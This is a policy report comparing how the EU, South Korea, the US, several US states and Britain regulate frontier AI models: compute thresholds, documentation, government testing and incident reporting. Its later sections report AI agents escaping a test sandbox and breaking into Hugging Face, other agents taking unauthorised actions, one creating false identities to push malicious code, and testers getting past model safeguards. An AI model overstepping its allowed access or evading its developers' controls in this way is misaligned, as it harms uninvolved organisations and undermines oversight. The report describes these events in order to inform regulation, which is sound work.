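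Whether the EU's rules cover a model's developer depends largely on the licence. If an American developer supplies a model to an American software firm, and the firm sells a product built on it in France, the Commission regards the developer as having placed the model on the EU market, unless the developer clearly excluded the EU in advance. If the developer did exclude the EU and the software firm sells in France anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider and would have to document the model, even though it did not train it.

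According to Lee, the Korean Act covers systems abroad that affect users or markets in South Korea. Its scope is at least as broad as the EU rule's, since an effect on the market could be enough for the Act to apply.

Both laws also require some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The EU requires every foreign developer of a general-purpose model, whatever its size, to appoint one before the model goes on sale, unless an open-source exemption applies. The representative must check that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and must keep a copy for ten years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Officials may deal with the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

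South Korea requires a representative only from companies that have no local address and meet at least one of these tests:

- total annual revenue above 1 trillion won, or about $662 million
- annual revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or about $6.6 million
- at least one million daily users in South Korea

The representative submits the results of safety measures for large models and asks the ministry to rule on whether a system is high-impact. Any violation by the representative counts as the foreign company's own, according to Chambers and Partners. Smaller foreign companies must still obey the Act, but the ministry has nobody in the country to contact about them.

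The American and British arrangements need no rules of this kind, because they involve a foreign developer only if it agrees to take part.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the model's parameters, or weights, so that others can run and modify it on their own computers. The AI Act exempts some of these developers from preparing technical documentation for officials and for firms that build on the model, and from appointing an EU representative. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because the parameters reveal little about which texts the developer used.

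The exemption covers only some open-weight models. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free, and the developer must publish information about the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users. A model is also excluded if it is available only on the developer's own website, alongside paid advertisements. Developers may require credit and may forbid particularly dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

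Systemic-risk models do not qualify for the open-source model exemption, so publishing the 400-billion-parameter model would not exempt its developer from any duties. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could qualify. The Act has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, such as a free chatbot program, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties.

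The open-source exemption and the one-third rule can leave a gap in the coverage of modified models. Thousands of people may modify a downloaded model, but hardly any will use enough compute to count as a provider. The original developer is then usually the only company with a model provider's duties, although it no longer controls the copies.

Korean law defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, which, read literally, includes a company that gives its model away. The American test depends on cyber capabilities, so publishing a model's parameters should not by itself exempt the model. Early review is especially valuable for models with published parameters, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

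### Compute or capability

A compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. In an undated count, the research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The count relies partly on Epoch AI's own estimates because many developers do not publish their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a range of 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

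South Korea's higher compute threshold will probably only delay the same problem. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Yet the Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model in the world met the Korean standard. The ministry may have counted only models whose compute the developer had confirmed, or it may have thought that Grok-3 failed the other criteria. Officials who cannot see a developer's records depend heavily on what the developer tells them.

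The EU has been debating its own threshold for more than a year. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April it had still not committed to a change, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would match South Korea's and remove the presumption for the 400-billion-parameter model.

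The best argument for using training compute to decide which models are covered is still that developers know how much they will use before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. Officials can therefore start asking questions while there is time to influence the tests.

Some ways of making a model more capable add little to its measured training compute. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the large model, so the small one can gain much of the large model's skill and stay below the compute threshold. A developer can also let a model run longer on each answer, which uses compute only after training.

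Testing capabilities directly avoids these problems but has others. Testers find only the dangers they look for, and a model may do worse in a test than it would for a determined attacker. If the benchmark is secret, outside researchers cannot check its quality.

EU law combines the two approaches by using compute only to create a presumption about capability. It defines that capability relative to the most advanced models of the day. A model that could help an attacker disable a power grid would remain just as dangerous after better models appeared, but its developer would have a stronger case for having it removed from the category. South Korea's "state-of-the-art" criterion may have the same effect. A fixed standard for dangerous capabilities would keep such a model covered, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

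Testing could settle much of the dispute. Officials could run the same cyber and biological tests on models above and below 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, including distilled and fine-tuned ones. If dangerous abilities almost never appeared below a threshold, compute would be a good way to choose which models to examine more closely. If they often appeared below it, raising the threshold would exempt even more models with those abilities. The Commission's decisions on developers' objections would help show how many models above 10²⁵ FLOP do not belong in the category.

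The case for capability tests depends on whether separate teams reach the same verdict on the same model, and on how often a model proves more dangerous in use than it appeared in tests. The NSA could compare its verdicts with later cyberattacks, but while its benchmark is classified, other governments would have to accept most of its conclusions without being able to check them.

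## What developers must document, test and show to governments

The EU requires more documents from model developers than South Korea does, and the British and US federal governments require none. British and American officials often test new models before release, with the developer's agreement. EU law does not require developers to allow such testing, and EU officials mostly read developers' own findings.

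### Four EU duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every developer of a general-purpose model, apart from the exemptions for some open-source models. In the current text, published by the European Commission, the developer must:

- write technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties
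- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

The technical documentation is for officials. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists some of the required contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and acceptable-use rules. The developer must keep the documentation up to date but has to hand it over only when officials ask. Under the Code of Practice, national authorities make these requests through the AI Office, and only when they strictly need the information for their supervision, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.

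The second duty matters most to companies like the software firm that builds a bank's customer-service assistant. If the model often makes mistakes when adding long lists of figures, the firm needs to know before it connects the model to account records. The developer can protect its trade secrets, but it must still tell customers about the model's limits.

EU copyright law lets authors and publishers forbid the copying of their works for data analysis, which includes AI training. A developer must explain in its copyright policy how it finds and respects these objections. Signatories of the Code also promise to obey robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated programs should not visit. They agree to avoid sites that authorities have flagged for piracy and to give copyright holders a contact for complaints, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future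 of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

Only the training summary has to be public. The AI Office's template asks for the main datasets and the websites from which the developer copied the most material. A newspaper can therefore probably find out whether its website was a major source, but a novelist usually cannot find out whether the training data included a particular book.

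### Further duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

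The Act does not set a pass mark for these tests. It defines a systemic risk broadly, as one that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, could have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the products built on a model. The full definition, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Developers may not be able to tell from these provisions which tests to run or when a risk is too high to release the model.

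The Code's safety chapter covers the first question in some detail and leaves most of the second to the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's text. A signatory writes one framework, which describes how it manages risk in general, and a model report for each model.

### What goes into the framework

In the framework, the developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept. For each of the main risks, it divides a model's possible capabilities into tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can do now. For cyberattacks, one tier might be a model that helps a skilled attacker work faster, and a higher tier might be a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself. The developer then describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the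 next one.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers

They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to elections or privacy.

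The developer also names the people responsible for these risks. One way to meet this commitment is to assign risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Otherwise, someone whose success depends on releasing the model would be judging whether it is safe.

### From a risk to a release decision

Before release, the developer follows the same steps for each risk. For biological weapons, it would start with scenarios, such as a person without laboratory training using the model to plan the production of a pathogen. It then gathers evidence from the scientific literature, experts and its own tests. In a *human uplift study*, for example, researchers compare how well volunteers do with and without access to the model, using a separate group for each. The tests must be thorough enough to draw out the model's full abilities, because weak tests can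 make a dangerous model look harmless.

The developer uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares these estimates with its risk tiers. It must leave a safety margin, because safeguards can fail and tests can miss some of the model's abilities. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. A signatory promises to release a model only after judging its risks acceptable, and to restrict or withdraw it later if necessary.

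The model report sets out the reasons for this judgement and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. For each relevant test, it includes the results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can use these examples to check whether the model failed a task or the developer marked a good answer as wrong. The developer must also describe how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. If no outside evaluator took part in the tests, the developer must show that one of the Code's exceptions applied.

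After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the strongest version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This does not apply if the model is similar to or safer than one that has already gone through the process. The developer may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

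The security commitments are mainly meant to stop thieves from copying a model's parameters. A developer must plan for dishonest insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### The Code's deadlines

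Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example signs the Code and has no framework yet. It notifies the Commission about the model on 1 June 2027 and releases it on 1 October. The Code's deadlines would be:

| Date | What the developer must have done |
|---|---|
| 29 June 2027 | Approved its framework |
| 6 July 2027 | Given the AI Office the full framework, if it approved it on 29 June |
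| 1 October 2027 | Completed the risk assessment and submitted the model report |
| 22 October 2027 | Submitted the full report, if it used the extension for developers acting in good faith and sent an interim report first |
| 1 April 2028 | Updated the report, if the model is still among its most capable and no exception applies |
| 1 October 2028 | Reviewed the framework |

The AI Office may therefore receive an incomplete model report on the day of release and the full version three weeks later. It receives the framework much earlier, but that does not contain the new model's results. Officials who disagree with the developer's judgement may have to say so after the public has started using the model.

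According to CSET (2025), setting the tiers in advance prevents a developer from quietly becoming more tolerant of risk just before a profitable release. The developer can still revise its framework but must record what it changed and why. The Code also went beyond what most companies were doing in mid-2025. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

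CSET's main criticism is that outsiders see very little. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive details. An independent scientist who wants to know why a developer considered its model safe may have to rely on the AI Office's assessment of a report the scientist cannot read.

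### Frameworks that the public can read

California's SB 53 requires developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. A developer must explain how it measures dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it uses, how it protects unreleased models from theft and whether it brings in outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year and publish any major change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

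The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in damage. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of how it assessed these risks and what it found. It must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The second summary is useful because a company may use a model in its own research for months before selling it.

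No official has to approve a California framework, and the law sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer can choose loose limits as long as it publishes them. But journalists, customers and rival developers can then compare those limits with other companies' and notice when a company relaxes them. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, so the public does not see everything that the AI Office would see under the EU's Code.

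From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish similar frameworks. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

### South Korea's safety duties

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act is much shorter than the Code. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, a covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of its AI system. It must also have a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of these measures to the science minister. Article 32 does not require outside evaluators or let officials test a model before release.

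The decree calls the systems covered by this article "high-performance" AI. The term is easy to confuse with "high-impact" AI, a separate category for uses such as hiring. Lee points out that one system can belong to both categories and must then meet both sets of duties.

The ministry left the details to a notice on safety measures. Under the September 2025 draft, as described by Baker Botts, a company would submit its first results within three months of confirmation that its system is covered. It would report again within a month of a major change or a newly discovered risk, and otherwise once a year. The drafts link these duties to the EU's AI Act and to a risk-management guide from NIST, the US standards institute, so a developer could probably reuse much of its EU documentation.

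The notice was still a draft seven months after the Act took effect. On 24 August 2026, BSA (2026), which represents the global software industry, asked the ministry to finish its wider revision of the Act before finalizing the notice. The request is reasonable, since companies would otherwise build procedures around rules that may soon change. But the duty in the Act already applies, and without a final notice each company has to decide what counts as a sufficient report.

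The notice may not matter much yet, because in January the government believed no model met all the criteria. It would be surprising if the ministry left out models above 10²⁶ FLOP for failing the other criteria, since they are the world's most advanced chatbots and millions of South Koreans use them.

### How AISI tests models

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has privileged access to companies' development methods and can support their safety decisions. Its researchers study cyberattacks and safeguards, as well as whether a model behaves as its developer intended and whether it could copy itself, manipulate people or evade attempts to control it.

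AISI reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 leading models. That figure includes tests after release, so it does not show how often developers gave access early enough to influence a launch. In July 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI had received early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). His statement does not cover other developers, such as Meta and xAI, and "core" may exclude some of the three companies' own products.

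There is good evidence that developers act on AISI's findings. In September 2025 OpenAI described AISI's tests of the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI had given AISI unreleased safeguards and a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some of them by changing its software and how it enforced its policies. Anthropic said the same month that one weakness found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that weakness.

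Both accounts come from the companies, which could choose what to disclose. AISI's own results suggest some progress. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Developers also employ their own testers, so the improvement is not all due to AISI. Progress has also been limited, as AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

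The institute has also found problems that a written report might have missed. eWeek describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which AISI tested the cyber skills of AI agents. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities online and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no actual harm.

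AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most that the models could do. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour. They do show how much voluntary access can include. They also show that testing can itself be dangerous, and that anyone who tests a powerful model, including a government, needs to keep it away from real systems.

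### American agreements and the 30-day review

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does similar work. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, it and its British counterpart tested new models from both companies before release.

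CAISI later found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one working day. An order from a regulator would probably not have produced a faster repair. But although CAISI had been given early access, it found the flaws in the released product, which customers were already using.

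CAISI can sometimes test models without the developer's permission, but only after they are public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' parameters, and found them much more likely than the American models it tested to comply with malicious requests.

Under the June 2026 executive order, a developer may also give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). These partners may receive the model before the public does, so the public release may come more than 30 days after the government gets access. Morrison Foerster advises companies that build products on these models to check how the early-access period could affect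 their own launch dates.

The White House official who told CBS News on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final gave no details of its contents. More than two months later, the administration had still not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question is especially important for Britain because, if the framework limits sharing, AISI could lose early access to American models even though their developers would like to continue providing it.

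### The EU's power to demand access

Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can require a developer to let it examine a model. The office may do this to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult the board of member states' representatives, and it can begin with an informal discussion of the developer's tests and safeguards.

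The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that officials may demand a model's source code, its parameters and access to the computers that run it, depending on the purpose of the evaluation. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also appoint outside experts. The Commission must assess these experts' independence, including by reviewing their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

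The Commission may require a developer to switch off the logs that record what officials do with the model, which would be difficult to obtain through a voluntary request. Switching off the logs keeps the test useful for longer, because a developer that can read the testers' questions could train its next model to answer them well without making it any safer.

Officials who use this power must give reasons and specify the access they need. The Act does not require developers to offer every new model for testing before release. In urgent cases the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market, but only if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

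The table below compares what developers must provide with what they can choose to provide.

| Jurisdiction | Documents | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Compulsory. Technical file on request; for signatories of the Code, a framework and a model report by release | Compulsory if the AI Office demands it for a permitted purpose |
| United States (federal) | None required of developers in general | Voluntary, through CAISI's agreements or for up to 30 days under the June order |
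| California, and New York from January 2027 | Published safety framework | None required before release |
| United Kingdom | None required | Voluntary, before and after release |
| South Korea | Results of safety measures, for covered models | None required before release under Article 32 |

### Should access be compulsory?

The best evidence for voluntary access is AISI's work with unreleased safeguards and with model versions that customers never see. This work supports the American argument that willing companies show officials more than a reporting duty would require.

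Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 that governments should help to test new models, but in April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of them had still not given Britain's AISI access before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Some of the delay was probably practical, since the institute was new and companies were unsure how to share a valuable model safely. By July 2026 Narayan could name three companies that did give early access. Cooperation had improved without a law, but ministers could not have forced the companies to move faster.

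Developers have also been late with information they had promised to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its main safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul summit. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. These delays show that a developer under pressure to launch may put off keeping a voluntary promise. They concerned information for the public, so they do not show that either company refused to let a government test its model.

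Testers can have little time even when a developer cooperates. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. A government team in that position can run its standard tests but has little time to investigate a strange result. The US order's 30 days would be an improvement if developers offered the full period, but the order sets this as a maximum and sets no minimum.

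A legal power would be most useful against a developer that has something to hide, and past successful cooperation is little evidence of how such a company would behave. The number of models AISI has tested cannot show whether voluntary cooperation is enough, because developers may not have offered it the important ones.

Compulsory access would not automatically bring earlier or better tests, though. The EU's power is strong, but its ordinary procedure allows a model to reach the market before officials have tested it. Using that power also takes skilled people. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and praised AISI for recruiting experts from leading developers. AISI already has a technical team of that size but no power to demand access to a model. A government would find it easier to write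 a new law than to hire a hundred people who understand these systems.

Legislators would also have to decide what a developer must hand over. eWeek notes that a law could cover only the underlying model or the complete agent, with its tools, passwords and internet access. The July tests suggest that this choice matters, because an agent can contact a software volunteer even if the model it is built on can only write text. If the law covered only the model, officials might never see the behaviour that worried AISI, even when a developer complied fully. But software firms that build on other companies' models might have to submit thousands of products if the law covered every agent.

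A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It would require developers of the most capable models to give a government institute access for a fixed minimum period before release, but would not make release depend on the institute's approval. Companies that already cooperate would have to change little, and those that don't would lose the advantage of launching first. The strongest objection is that four governments could each demand a separate month for testing. They could reduce the delay by testing at the same time or accepting one another's results, but the secrecy of the American framework makes both harder.

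Better records would help show whether even this narrower rule is necessary. For each major release, AISI and CAISI could publish when they received the model, how complete their access was and whether the developer fixed serious problems before launch, all without revealing how to defeat any safeguard. A legal duty would add little if nearly all developers gave several weeks' access and acted on the results, but it would be hard to argue that voluntary access was enough if the same few companies repeatedly gave it late or not at all.

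## What must be reported after an AI incident

Tests before release miss some dangers, so officials also need reports from developers when a model causes harm or escapes control. By July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted rules requiring such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's reporting requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

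### Two duties in the EU

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible ways to correct them. It must also tell national authorities where appropriate, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

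- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The Act doesn't set a number of days for "undue delay", but the Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The time runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

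The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list does not include them. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the listed harms.

Article 73 contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but companies do not have to follow it until December 2027 or August 2028. Suppose a bank finds that its loan-screening tool marks down applicants from one ethnic group. The bank would have to tell the software firm that sold the tool, and the firm would have to report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The firm would normally have 15 days, which can start when the bank discovers the problem. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting form for this duty.

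### Deadlines elsewhere

California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. New York will give developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred.

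South Korea's AI Basic Act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. The nearest equivalent is in the September 2025 draft notice, which sets a one-month limit for reporting a newly discovered risk from a covered large model. An incident might reveal such a risk. An older South Korean law requires online service providers to report intrusions within 24 hours, but that duty applies to the company that was hacked, not to the developer of the model that did the hacking.

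| Framework | Who tells whom | Deadline | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk models | Developer tells the AI Office | Without undue delay. Under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | System provider tells a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
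| United States (federal) | Nobody | None | No general duty |
| California | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Applies |
| New York | Developer tells the state | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | Developer of a covered model tells MSIT | None for individual incidents; a month for new risks under the draft notice | Act applies; notice still a draft in August |
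| United Kingdom | Undecided | Undecided | General duty under consideration |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and kept them in an isolated test environment. The models escaped onto the internet and, looking for answers to the test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems entirely by themselves.

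OpenAI published its account of the dates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
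| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

If the Code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to report to the AI Office. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July if the state's law had been in force.

### What each government learned

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, say that OpenAI told the AI Office about the case and argue that the Act required it to. But according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI informed officials at the same time as the public, or later.

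The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after the announcement. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an association of small European technology firms described Europe's initial response as "silence".

Once it had those powers, the Commission sent information requests to developers of the most advanced models, as it confirmed on 29 August. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

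In November the Commission asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

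No US federal law required OpenAI to report the incident. Hugging Face said it had told law enforcement agencies. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had done the same. An OpenAI spokesperson later said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

California's law was in force but probably did not apply. The break-in killed and injured nobody and fell far short of the law's threshold for catastrophic damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, except in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. KQED concluded that this exception covered OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not their honesty. Even without the exception, the deception would have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

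South Korea's Act gave the ministry no clear right to a report, since the government had believed in January that it covered no models. Britain had no reporting duty. Officials in both countries could read OpenAI's public statement, and some may have heard about the incident privately, since Britain's AISI already worked with the company.

British ministers responded in October with plans for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the changes would include reporting serious incidents and near misses, and making sure that serious incidents "can be properly reviewed" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The government has not decided which companies would have to report, or how quickly.

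### Models that were never for sale

The main model in the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) never intended to release. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, argues that the reporting duty may therefore not cover such models, even when they carry systemic risk.

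The case for a duty to report is stronger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available and which OpenAI says copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. If only the prototype had taken part, the AI Office might have had no right to a report about much the same break-in. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

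Legislators could close this gap by requiring any company with a systemic-risk model on the market to report serious incidents involving any of its models, including those it uses only internally. Covino and colleagues recommend standard reporting rules for internal models in the United States, where state laws probably would not have required a report either.

### When does a company know?

Nearly all the deadlines depend on what the company knows. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report months after an incident and still meet the deadline. Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would have to come with proper oversight of agents while they run. She pointed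 to an OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose.

Companies also have to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. In September the Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about a May incident in which thousands of the company's agents had allegedly taken over a German website. Nobody had died and no critical infrastructure had failed. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the case met the Act's definition. Yet according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Because the definition is so loose, the AI Office's records may reflect a company's caution, or its wish to look cooperative,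 as much as how dangerous the incidents were.

### Harm in another country

Under Article 73, a company reports to the authority in the member state where the incident happened, so nobody in the EU would receive a report about harm in Canada. Article 55 has no such rule, but the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, so a developer could argue that an attack on an American company's computers falls outside the duty. The Commission asked where incidents had affected the EU, which suggests that it considers location important.

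Where an incident happened should matter less for preventing others. The Medicare incident is as useful a warning to Europeans as the one in Germany, because OpenAI offers its models in both places. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said that such incidents are often international and likely to happen again. She is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

### Should companies report near misses?

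A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, for example because an engineer cut off an agent that had reached the internet without permission. The OECD's incident monitor similarly distinguishes "incidents" from "hazards". It classed the Hugging Face case as an incident because the attack compromised the company's systems.

The AI Act does not mention near misses. Signatories of the Code must consider them when identifying risks, and may have to revise their framework or model report because of them. According to Hennis, however, the Code's reporting commitment covers only serious incidents, so officials may learn about a near miss only through a revised document.

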